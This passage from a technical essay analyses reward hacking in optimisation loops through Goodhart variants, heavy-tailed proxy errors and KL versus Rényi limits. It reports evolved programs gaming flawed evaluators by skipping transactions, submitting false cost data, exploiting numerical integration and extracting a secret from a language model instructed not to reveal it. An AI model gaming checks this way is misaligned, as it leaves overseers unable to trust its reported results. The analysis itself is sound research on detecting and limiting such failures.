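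It is harder to say whether gpt-5-mini would have written the three-transaction scheduler from the task alone, but the October comparison provides some indirect evidence. Before the audit, AdaEvolve's best score was 5.06 times the best from fresh samples, so the best of the 8,000 samples scored about 4,200. A sample that used the same trick would have scored around 21,000, so apparently none of them used it. By the 3/n rule, the base model probably writes this kind of program less than once in 2,700 samples.

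But evolution rarely found the trick either. Only two of the 120 runs across the three methods did, which is about one discovery per 12,000 candidates. If fresh samples used the trick at that rate, a pool of 8,000 would contain no examples of it about half the time. Even at AdaEvolve's rate of two discoveries in 8,000 candidates, the pool would contain none 14% of the time. So the empty pool doesn't show that sampling can't find the trick. AdaEvolve also found it early, which suggests that it didn't take a long series of edits. If the true rate among fresh samples is one in 12,000, best-of-12,000 would return the flawed scheduler 63% of the time because of a flaw in the evaluator, without any drift.

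After the first discovery, iteration made the trick much more common. In the worst run, Oved and colleagues found that the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the trick, and over a third of all candidates got the same score. Given only the task, the model probably uses the trick less than once in 2,700 attempts, so in this run it used it at least 900 times as often.

This limits what a developer can do once someone notices the flaw. With best-of-n, the developer can discard the winner and take the runner-up, which is an independent draw. In the worst run, though, the next 68 programs had the same flaw. The audit dropped three runs because their high scorers were all exploits.

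Selection between runs also played a part. About 5% of AdaEvolve's runs found the trick, so a developer who ran it three times would have about a 15% chance of seeing it. Oved and colleagues ran it 40 times and took the best result, which is a single round of best-of-40 selection among whole runs. At a rate of 5%, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 40 runs finds the trick.

PRISM and Cloudcast also had flawed evaluators. PRISM's scoring could accept a server that answered only 2% of requests, although a separate check kept such programs out of the results. Without that check, they would have been the top-scoring programs in 22 of the 120 runs, which is about one discovery per 1,100 candidates. If fresh samples had the same fault at that rate, the pool of 8,000 would contain about seven examples, so plain sampling may well find this flaw easily. Oved and colleagues count the faulty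 winners among evolved runs but not the faulty programs among fresh samples. For PRISM, the missing count should be easy to produce, because the logs already record how many requests each program served.

On Cloudcast, the simulator calculated a plan's cost from network data that the program itself submitted. Two of the 113 winning programs that could be rerun in the audit submitted false data, so the simulator calculated only a fraction of their plans' true cost. One of them was EvoX's best program, and removing it cut EvoX's lead over sampling from 8% to 5%.

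With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the audit found three Cloudcast winners with false prices but no incomplete schedules among 118 transaction-scheduling winners. This is weak evidence that Gemini avoids the scheduling trick, because even if its runs found the trick at the same rate as runs with gpt-5-mini, there would be about a 14% chance of seeing no examples in 118 runs.

Circle packing and Heilbronn have evaluators that check the whole output, and the audit found no exploits in any of their 240 runs. With gpt-5-mini, these were also the tasks on which sampling seemed least able to match the evolved programs, while the flaws appeared on tasks where fresh samples did nearly as well. If drift were the main cause of evaluator failures, one would expect more failures where evolution went furthest beyond sampling. The results fit a simpler explanation, that failures depend more on how thorough the evaluator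 is than on how long the search runs. But five tasks are too few to settle this, and with Gemini, evolution had a large lead on Cloudcast, where winning programs also gave false prices.

AlphaEvolve provides better candidates for flaws that take many steps to exploit. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the setup instead of finding real solutions. One case arose in a problem that asks how few triangles a network can contain at each density of links. The answer is a known curve. AlphaEvolve had to produce 100 networks, each giving one point on or above the curve. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines and gave better scores for a smaller area underneath.

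The straight lines were the flaw, because the curve bulges upwards in places and a line between two valid points can pass below it, through combinations that no network can achieve. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and so scored better than the true optimum.

Moving a point slightly can improve this score slightly, so a loop could reach the flaw through many small gains. Fresh samples from the base model might also have reached it, because the ends of the bulges correspond to networks that are among the first examples a mathematician would try. In these networks, the nodes are split into equal groups and every pair of nodes from different groups is linked. But Georgiev and colleagues deliberately did not tell AlphaEvolve what the problem was and asked only for lists of numbers, so it is unclear whether the base model would have proposed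 such networks at the start.

On another problem, AlphaEvolve suggested mathematical functions directly, and the evaluator estimated their integrals numerically. According to Georgiev and colleagues, it "always eventually" found a highly irregular function that exploited the estimation method and got an impossibly high score. In a third experiment, the evolved programs had to guess a hidden function and could question a cheap language model that had been given it. The model had instructions not to reveal the function, but after a while the programs asked questions that sometimes got it to do so. "Eventually" and "after a while" suggest that these exploits took some iteration to find. But without a count of attempts or a comparison with fresh samples, the exploits could also have been rare outputs that sampling without selection would have produced just as soon.

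For most of these problems, Georgiev and colleagues used what they call search mode, in which drift is harder to define. The evolved program is itself a search procedure that gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object so far, and it may try millions of objects. If the score has a flaw, an ordinary optimisation routine that a coding model would write on request could exploit it within a single evaluation. The program would then be well inside the base model's effective support, but the object it produces might not be. AlphaEvolve's best answer to one problem was an irregular function with 50,000 steps, which a language model would be very unlikely to write out number by number. Measuring how unusual the programs are can therefore miss most of the drift in the objects that the evaluator scores.

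## Extremal Goodhart: a relation that stops holding

The transaction-scheduling evaluator gives higher scores to schedules that finish earlier, which ranks complete schedules correctly. But it gave its highest score to a program that left out 297 of 300 transactions. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this kind of failure extremal Goodhart, in which selection for a high score moves outputs into a region where the earlier relation between score and goal no longer holds. The paper expands a list of four Goodhart effects that Garrabrant posted in December 2017.

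Regressional Goodhart, the simplest of the four, requires only that the score be true quality plus random error. The top scorer probably has a lucky error as well as high quality, so its score overstates how good it is. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the score, or its causes, in a way that doesn't carry over to the goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent with its own goals exploits people's use of the score to select, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

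In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, selection means accepting everything that scores above a threshold. They mention evolutionary selection, in which the winners of one generation shape the next, only in a footnote, because the basic effects can occur without it. But repeated selection can take a search much further into the region where the relation fails.

### The two forms

In the first form of extremal Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, the proxy is too simple. It approximates the true relation well on the outputs people observed, but the terms it leaves out grow as selection moves away from those outputs. For example, a straight line can fit a gentle curve closely over a short stretch but miss it badly further on.

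The second form is a change of regime, in which different causes start to matter. For example, wind-speed instruments may read too low once the wind exceeds their design range, so a relation between measured speed and storm damage fails for the worst storms even if it held exactly for ordinary ones.

Suppose the courier firm scores delivery plans by kilometres driven. Among ordinary plans, less driving means earlier deliveries. The loop then finds plans that load nearly all the parcels into a few vans. These plans need very little driving, but the vans queue for hours at the loading dock. Delivery times now depend on loading time, which the score leaves out because it hardly varied among ordinary plans.

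### Telling it apart from noise

Writers often don't distinguish clearly between regressional and extremal Goodhart. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) defines the regressional kind as a correlation that holds on the training distribution and weakens under optimisation, which is close to Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of the extremal kind. Its example is a coding agent that writes fast code nobody can maintain when it is pushed hard to optimise for speed.

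One test is whether more precise measurement on ordinary outputs would remove the failure. If the courier firm times each program once on a busy computer, some programs win because the computer happened to be idle during their run. Averaging 100 timings cuts that noise by a factor of ten and removes most of the failure, so this failure is regressional. More timings would not reveal that a program is unmaintainable or never checks a parcel's weight. Those failures are extremal if speed was a fair guide to quality among ordinary programs. Many real failures are a mixture of the two, and the test then shows how much of the problem better measurement could solve.

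*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that regressional Goodhart doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The objection has some force, because Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse under pressure for control, whereas under regressional Goodhart the regularity survives. Outputs with a given score are as good on average as before, and the only mistake is to assume that they are as good as the score suggests.

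### A noiseless example

The breeding model can show extremal Goodhart without any noise. Suppose the trait x has a standard deviation of 1 among base outputs, the proxy score is U = x, and true quality is V = x − x²/20. The proxy's error is x²/20, which is at most 0.2 for the 95% of base outputs with x between −2 and 2. The correlation between score and quality on base outputs is 0.998, so the proxy would pass almost any validation study.

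With 16 revisions per generation and no pull back towards ordinary outputs, x rises by 1.77 a generation.

| Generation | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 10.6 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 17.7 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 21.2 | −1.3 |

Quality peaks around generation 6 and falls below the base model's average of −0.05 by generation 12, while the score rises at a constant rate. The table uses the average x in each generation. Including random variation around that average would lower the quality figures by at most 0.2.

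*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls such a turning point the hacking threshold. The paper proves that quality either keeps moving in one direction or has exactly one turning point if a single parameter controls the strength of selection and certain other conditions hold, including a bounded true reward. A loop that passes through several changes of regime could have more than one turning point.

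A single round of selection would never reach the turning point in practice. Quality peaks at x = 10, and best-of-n would need about 10²³ draws to find an output that far out. For any realistic n, more draws give better results. The best of 160 base outputs has a quality of about 2.3. The loop reaches 5.0 after six generations (96 draws), but after ten generations (160 draws) it does slightly worse than best-of-160. A developer who tested this proxy only with best-of-n would see no sign of the later decline.

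Noise does far less damage here. Suppose quality is x, and a different proxy measures x with random error as large as the natural variation in x. Its correlation with quality on base outputs is only 0.71. Selection then raises quality by 1.25 per generation, instead of the 1.77 it would gain without noise. After ten generations quality reaches 12.5, compared with 2.0 for the proxy whose correlation was 0.998. If revisions inherit their parents' errors, the score rises to 25, but quality still reaches 12.5. Correlation on ordinary outputs is therefore a poor guide to which proxy is safer in a loop.

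*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses a more general case in which quality and error are jointly normal and may be correlated. If quality has variance a, error has variance b and their covariance is c, expected quality rises with the score at a rate of (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). The numerator is the covariance between score and quality, so if the proxy is positively correlated with quality on ordinary outputs, expected quality rises with the score at every score and extremal Goodhart cannot occur.

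Even so, the correlation among the very highest scorers falls towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart, because quality keeps rising. A vanishing correlation among the highest scorers therefore does not by itself show that selection has become harmful. They call Goodhart weak if quality stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if quality falls towards its minimum, as it does in the quadratic example. *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that harm can be unlimited if the chance of very large errors depends on true quality.

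The quadratic example also shows that premise 3 doesn't settle whether the loop passes the peak in quality. If revisions keep 80% of their parent's advantage, the loop stalls at 8.8 standard deviations. That is far beyond the base model's effective support, but quality there is about 4.9, close to the best possible. The loop passes the peak only if revisions keep more than about 82% of the advantage.

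### Could ordinary outputs have given a warning?

In the quadratic example, a better formula would help, and people might be able to find one by studying ordinary outputs. More precise scores would not help, because the scores have no measurement error.

Suppose people rate the quality of m base outputs, with noise of one standard deviation in each rating. An analyst fits a curve to estimate the bend, the coefficient of x², whose true value is 0.05. The estimate has a standard error of 1/√(2m). With 100 ratings the standard error is 0.07, which is too large to detect the bend. With 800 ratings it is 0.025 and the bend is just detectable, but a typical 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 0.1, so the peak could be anywhere from x = 5 upwards.

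Even that estimate assumes that one quadratic curve holds everywhere. If a new cause becomes dominant at x = 4, only about one base output in 30,000 is extreme enough to reveal it. Carefully studying ordinary outputs can therefore sometimes correct a proxy that is too simple, but it gives almost no protection against a relation that changes at extreme values.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

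*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this pattern to define reward hacking. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The paper counts a reward as a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward in the situations and actions that some base policy produces, though the two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

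In one of their experiments, a few self-driving cars help to regulate simulated motorway traffic. The true goal is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When cars drive as people usually do, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But optimising for average speed produced cars that blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely, while the cars on the ramps stopped and their commutes became arbitrarily long. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the relation between speed and commuting time in human driving gave no information about this behaviour.

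They ran the same comparison in five environments. The table shows median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained with a penalty for leaving the base policy's usual situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
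| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy every time. Outside chatbot training, the proxies are hand-written formulas, so noisy measurement can't explain those failures. Training on the same proxies beat the base policy when a penalty kept the new policy close to it, which suggests that the failures happened because the policies had left ordinary behaviour. But the penalty also weakens the optimisation, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. Laidlaw and colleagues also report the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a developer normally couldn't observe the true reward.

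### Hard cases

Some proxies fail on common outputs too. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of the true reward with its sign reversed, a flaw that checking a few ordinary outputs would expose. Optimising this proxy lowers the true reward, but they don't count that as reward hacking because the reversed reward was never a reasonable proxy.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a less obvious example with three possible outputs.

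| Output | Base model's probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between score and quality is about 0.88 under the base model, but the worst output has the highest score. Best-of-4 raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.84. By n = 19, selection returns the worst output so often that average quality is below 0.74, and at n = 100 it is 0.47. This decline requires no drift, because the worst output was already in the base model's effective support. It still looks like extremal Goodhart, since the proxy is a good guide until selection becomes strong. A sample of 100 base outputs would miss the worst output only 13% of the time, so ordinary validation could have caught the problem.

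Distance from the base model alone doesn't show that an output is bad, because excellent outputs can be just as far from it as bad ones. For example, a computer can check all 227,920 sets of three points among AlphaEvolve's 112 grid points and confirm that none forms an isosceles triangle.

An output can also be the best choice even though its score is badly wrong. In generation 6 of the quadratic example, the winner scores 10.6 and has a quality of 5.0, which is almost the highest possible. A developer who wanted the best output would be right to keep it, but would greatly overestimate its performance by relying on the score.

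Some proxies extrapolate correctly because they encode what makes an output good. A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic. If it applies those rules correctly, any proof that passes is valid, however long or strange it is. People understand why it works, so they can trust it on a new proof without first testing it on similar ones. But a search can still exploit what the checker doesn't cover. The formal statement may not be the one the user had in mind, the software may have a bug, and a valid proof may be of no interest to anyone.

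### Unvalidated scores and mistaken scores

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes a model into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered. A score outside the validated region may still be right, even though there is no longer evidence for trusting it, so the survey's claim that the proxy breaks down there is too strong as a general rule.

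Suppose the bend in the quadratic example had the opposite sign, so that true quality were x + x²/20. On base outputs, the proxy's errors would be exactly the same size and its correlation with true quality would still be 0.998. But in generation 10, where the score is 17.7, true quality would be 33.4 instead of 2.0. With no bend, it would be 17.7. A validation study that reported only the correlation and the size of the errors would give the same results for both bends.

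Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, state the loss of evidence formally. They consider every possible true reward that has a given correlation, r, with the proxy under a reference policy, and look for the worst one. Where the reference policy never goes, the correlation requirement becomes "vacuous", and the true reward can be arbitrarily bad. Elsewhere, the improvement over the reference policy is at least

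r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

Here P is the average proxy score under the new policy, on a scale where scores under the reference policy have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The χ² divergence is the average density ratio under the new policy, minus one. The first term is the improvement the proxy predicts, and the second is the most that the unexplained part of the true reward could subtract from it.

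In the quadratic example, the reference policy is the base model's distribution. For the first generation's winners, the formula guarantees an improvement of 1.62 standard deviations, and the actual improvement is 1.64. From the second generation onwards it guarantees nothing, because the density ratio grows so quickly in the far tail that its average is infinite. Quality still keeps rising until about generation 6, when the proxy starts to mislead.

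*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* also found that a policy can move far from the logged data without going wrong. In this small experiment, a language model played Wordle, a word-guessing game. Some policies exploited a flawed score, and others improved honestly. The experiment tested whether each policy could be evaluated by reweighting logged games from an earlier one. A measure of how much of the logged data remained usable was 0.00 for every exploiting policy tested and 0.03 for the best honest one, both too low for a reliable estimate. The study used a single random seed and a model with half a billion parameters.

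Premise 4 therefore requires both distance from the base model and outputs within the loop's reach that the proxy over-scores by enough to beat real improvements. Selected outputs are more likely to be over-scored than novel outputs in general, because an overestimate helps an output win. But training on a flawed score doesn't always produce a policy that exploits it. In the Wordle experiments, all seven attempts to produce one failed. One score gave more credit for a correct letter in the wrong place than in the right one, yet training on it raised the share of games solved from 57.5% to 68%. Exploiting that flaw scored only about 0.04 more than playing well, so the easiest way to raise the score was still to get better at the game.

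## Heavy-tailed errors and the limits of a KL budget

Let the proxy score be U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the proxy's error. A high U can come from a high V or a high X, and strong selection favours whichever is easier to find, which depends partly on how quickly each becomes rare at high values. In the Wordle experiments, better play was usually easier to find. But if very large errors are more common than very good outputs, selection mostly finds errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a limit on KL divergence gives no protection in that case.

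### Light and heavy tails

The tail of an error distribution is the probability that the error exceeds t, for large values of t. A tail is light if it falls at least as fast as some exponential, and heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential. Normally distributed errors have light tails. An error that exceeds t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1, has a heavy tail. A normal error with a standard deviation of 1 is about 10⁶⁵ times less likely to exceed 20 than to exceed 10, while the heavy-tailed error is only four times less likely.

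A model with a maximum output length can produce only finitely many outputs, so the error has a maximum and its distribution can't be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed formula fits it well over that range.

### Raising the score at almost no KL cost

Suppose the error follows the 1/t² rule. The mean error is then 2, and errors above t average 2t. Take a policy that behaves like the base model, except that it produces errors above t with probability 10/t instead of 1/t². This raises the mean score by about (10/t) × 2t = 20, whatever the value of t.

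| t | Base probability of an error above t | New probability | Density ratio | KL divergence in nats | Rise in mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 0.60 | 19.8 |
| 10⁴ | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁵ | 0.01 | 20 |
| 10⁶ | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 10⁷ | 0.00015 | 20 |

The KL divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the density ratio. Between the last two rows, the probability falls by a factor of 100 while the logarithm rises only from 11.5 to 16.1, so the divergence shrinks. The mean can also rise without limit. Replacing 10/t with 1,000/t and setting t = 10⁸ raises the mean score by 2,000 with a KL divergence of only 0.00024 nats.

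If errors are light-tailed, a small KL budget limits how far their mean can rise. Raising the mean of a normal error by 20 standard deviations requires at least 200 nats. If the error exceeds t with probability e^(−t), raising its mean by 20 requires at least 17 nats. A bounded score is safer still in this respect. If a judge gives marks from 1 to 10, a change of 0.01 nats can't raise the average mark by more than about 0.64.

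In the middle row, 999 outputs in 1,000 still come from the base model's ordinary distribution, so average quality hardly changes. Someone who read 100 outputs would have a 90% chance of seeing nothing unusual. A larger KL budget doesn't necessarily help. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, using one nat on quality raises it by 1.4, while using the same nat on errors can raise the score without limit. An optimiser that maximises the score within its KL budget will therefore use almost none of that budget on quality.

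Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, which they define as a very high proxy score with no more true quality than the base model has. The name is stronger than the definition, since a model that is no better than the base model may still be perfectly usable. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Training relies on samples, and an error above 10⁴ would appear only about once in 100 million of them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed KL penalty would more likely let both the score and the divergence grow, in which case quality could grow too. They are less hopeful about methods that hold the divergence at a fixed target.

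### Which results need independence

Some of the results assume, and others do not, that error is independent of quality, meaning that the size of X gives no information about V.

| How the method optimises | Tail | Independence assumed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any KL limit | Heavy-tailed score | No | Some policies have an arbitrarily high mean score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence |
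| Any KL limit | Light-tailed score | No | A small KL divergence allows only a small rise in the mean score |
| A KL penalty that shrinks towards zero | Light-tailed error and quality, with no upper limit on quality | Yes | Average quality grows without limit |
| Accepting outputs above a rising threshold | Heavy-tailed error, much lighter-tailed quality | Yes | Average quality returns to the base model's average |
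| Accepting outputs above a rising threshold | Error lighter than any exponential, no upper limit on quality | Yes | Average quality grows without limit |

The first result holds for language models as well as for abstract distributions of scores, because a model that writes one token at a time can reproduce any reweighting of complete outputs. To conclude that quality, V, stays near the base level, Kwa and colleagues must also assume that V is light-tailed. The second result then applies to V, so a small KL divergence can't change its average much.

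The printed statement of the third result leaves out independence, but the paper's discussion lists it as an assumption. The best policy under a KL penalty β multiplies each output's probability by e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). If V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V, so quality improves exactly as it would if the method had optimised true quality with the same penalty.

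Most program-evolving loops are closer to threshold selection, since they keep high scorers without a KL penalty. The table below compares two independent errors when quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Share of outputs accepted | Average quality with a normal error (standard deviation 1) | Average quality with a 1/t² error |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 17% | 1.05 | 0.84 |
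| 4.6% | 1.48 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 1.88 | 0.21 |
| 0.01% | 2.80 | 0.02 |

With the heavy-tailed error, moderate selection works about as well as it does with the normal error. Selecting beyond about the top sixth mostly replaces good outputs with badly over-scored ones. An error with an exactly exponential tail is on the boundary between light and heavy tails. If it exceeds t with probability e^(−t), average quality levels off at 1 as the threshold rises.

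### Penalising large density ratios

KL divergence fails here because it averages the logarithm of the density ratio, which changes little when the ratio goes from 10⁵ to 10⁷. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) studies Rényi divergence as a replacement. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average density ratio, so a rare output with a huge ratio contributes much more than it does to KL. The order-2 divergence is 4.6 nats for all three policies in the first table, but the order-3 divergence rises with t, from 8.1 nats at t = 10⁴ to 10.4 at t = 10⁶.

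Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi budget limits the rise in the mean score for tails of the form e^(−t^θ), including the heavy ones with θ below 1. Their theorem doesn't cover power laws such as 1/t². For that tail, a Rényi budget of order 2 is just too weak to guarantee a limit, but any higher order is enough. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that quality will rise with the score.

In their main experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model and used a larger reward model to score the results. To create heavy tails, they raised each training score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping its sign. With a KL penalty, the larger reward model's scores rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they rose and levelled off. But all the runs used the same penalty weight, and a Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than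 the KL divergence. The Rényi runs may therefore have done better partly because the penalty was stronger overall.

Raising scores to a power can make their tail heavier, but it keeps their order, so it would not affect best-of-n. The heaviness of the tail alone therefore matters little in a loop that uses only the ranking. The result depends on whether the top-ranked outputs scored highly because of quality or error.

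### How tails compound over rounds

A KL limit of 0.01 nats immediately allows the policy in the middle row of the first table. But that policy has a density ratio of 10⁵, and one round of best-of-16 allows a ratio of at most 16. Five rounds with exact retraining raise that limit to 16⁵, or about 1.05 million. The chance of an error above 10⁴ is then about 1%, ten times what that policy requires. The policy with t = 10⁶ requires a sixth round.

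The next table shows how the average error grows under such a loop if all outputs are equally good, so the score is only error.

| Tail of the error | Base average | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| e^(−t) | 1 | 3.4 | 14 | 28 |
| e^(−√t) | 2 | 13 | 210 | 800 |
| 1/t² | 2 | 7.1 | 1,800 | 1.9 million |

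Zhang and colleagues show that for tails of the form e^(−t^θ), the average score under best-of-n grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ), and conclude that best-of-n avoids the worst of the problem. In a loop, however, ln n grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The average error grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds for a normal error, and roughly as the square of that number for a tail of e^(−√t). With a 1/t² tail, each round multiplies the average error by about four.

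A real loop that makes only 80 draws in five rounds is likely to reach such errors only if its variation step can enlarge smaller ones. If it can, the loop may produce a heavy tail that was not there at the start. Suppose each revision either doubles or halves its parent's error, with equal probability. After 20 revisions without selection, the median error is the same as at the start, but the mean is 87 times as large, because in a few lines of descent the error has doubled far more often than it has halved. The errors approach a log-normal distribution, which is heavy-tailed, even though no revision more than doubles an error. If selection kept the largest error among 16 revisions, the error would double in almost every generation and be about a million times its original size after 20.

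### The link to Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang approach the same question by asking how strongly score and quality are correlated among the top-scoring share of outputs, and how that correlation changes as the share shrinks. They assume independence and work through several combinations of tails.

| Quality | Error | What happens among the highest scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Exponential | The correlation reaches zero and average quality stops rising |
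| Normal | Normal | The correlation falls towards zero very slowly while average quality keeps rising |
| Bounded | Power law | The correlation becomes negative, and average quality rises, then falls back to the base average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The correlation approaches one |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | The correlation becomes negative |

The negative correlations are surprising, since a better output has a higher score for any given error. They arise because the higher the threshold a power-law error has to exceed, the further it exceeds it on average. With the 1/t² tail and a score threshold of 100, an output of quality 0 needs an error of at least 100, and such errors average 200. An output of quality 1 needs an error of at least 99, and such errors average 198, for an average score of 199. Among accepted outputs, the worse one therefore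 has the higher average score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for thick-tailed errors from the bounded cases. If score and quality have correlation ρ on ordinary outputs, selecting a share smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Best-of-16 selects roughly the top sixteenth, which would require about 0.998. Five exact rounds select roughly the top millionth, which would require a correlation within 10⁻¹² of perfect, and no validation study could establish that. The rule is much too strict for light-tailed errors, under which quality can keep rising indefinitely.

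They also suspect that feedback between an algorithm and its surroundings tends to create heavy tails. In their simulation, a system recommends content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever the system has already shown. The test used to choose the system underestimates this drift. Across the 100,000 settings they drew, test score and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting had a true satisfaction of 56,539, but the one with the highest test score had only 986.

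The heavy tail in that simulation may come mainly from the satisfaction formula rather than the feedback. Satisfaction at each step is one divided by the sum of 0.00001 and the squared distance between the content and the user's preference, so a single near-perfect match can add as much as 100,000. Dividing by something that can get close to zero is a common way to produce extreme scores. The transaction-scheduling evaluator, which divided by the makespan plus one, had a similar weakness.

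### When error depends on quality

Independence is a strong assumption for a proxy built to track quality. A reward model's errors probably depend on the kind of output it is scoring, and so does the quality of that output.

Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case in which large errors occur mainly on bad outputs and become more likely as quality falls. Quality is never below zero and averages 1. In one version of their model, the error across all outputs has exactly the 1/t² tail. If error were independent of quality, strong selection would bring average quality back to 1. With this dependence, the average quality of outputs above a high threshold m falls as 1/m², so it is about 0.01 at a threshold of 10 and approaches zero, the worst possible value, as m rises. Measuring the error's tail would not distinguish the two cases.

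In this model, a lighter tail does more harm. With a tail of 1/t⁴ instead of 1/t², very large errors are rarer, but they occur on even worse outputs, and average quality falls as 1/m⁴. This is a worked example, not a general theorem, but it shows that a lighter tail is not always safer.

Light-tailed errors can also fail without independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs with quality between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get a perfectly accurate score. If every output had the larger error, quality would grow without limit under selection. Making the proxy exact for the best outputs removes the errors that helped them compete, and average quality levels off at 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, apparently by mistake.)

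Dependence between error and quality may also explain why quality rose and then fell in the overoptimisation curves from Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't produce a fall, yet the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that policies optimised for high error pick up features that people dislike. They also allow that the reward models behind the original curves could have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

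### Measurements of reward-model tails

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models that are now old, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores of the Llama texts were close to normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. They measured the score U because they could not observe the error directly. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error, but a heavy-tailed error and heavy-tailed quality could in principle cancel each other out.

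They then searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored about 2.6 points above Llama's average, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340 nats. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 in mean score, or roughly 500 nats per point. The 1/t² example with t = 10⁴ needs only about 0.0005 nats per point. Keeping only the best 1.6 outputs in a million would use the same 13.35 nats and raise the mean of a normally distributed score by almost five standard deviations. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so there may be an exploit that needs fewer nats per point.

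Sampling can also miss a rare flaw. Suppose one Llama text in a million triggered a flaw worth 10,000 points. A sample of 16,000 texts would have a 98% chance of containing no example, and then no plot would show the flaw. Yet a policy with a KL divergence of 0.006 nats from the base model could raise the flaw's frequency to one in 1,000 and the mean score by 10. Such a score fails in the same way as a heavy-tailed one, though it has no heavy tail in the mathematical sense.

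Evidence from 2026 is still thin. Zhang and colleagues report that widely used open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the researchers had to create heavy tails artificially. They also trained a model to attack a newer reward model with 8 billion parameters. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the reward model's scores grew heavier than a normal distribution's. Its scores kept rising, while those from a second reward model rose and then fell. Rényi penalties weakened both effects. The second reward model is only another proxy, and a deliberate attack is harsher than most selection loops, but the experiment shows that optimisation against a reward model can change the tail of its scores.

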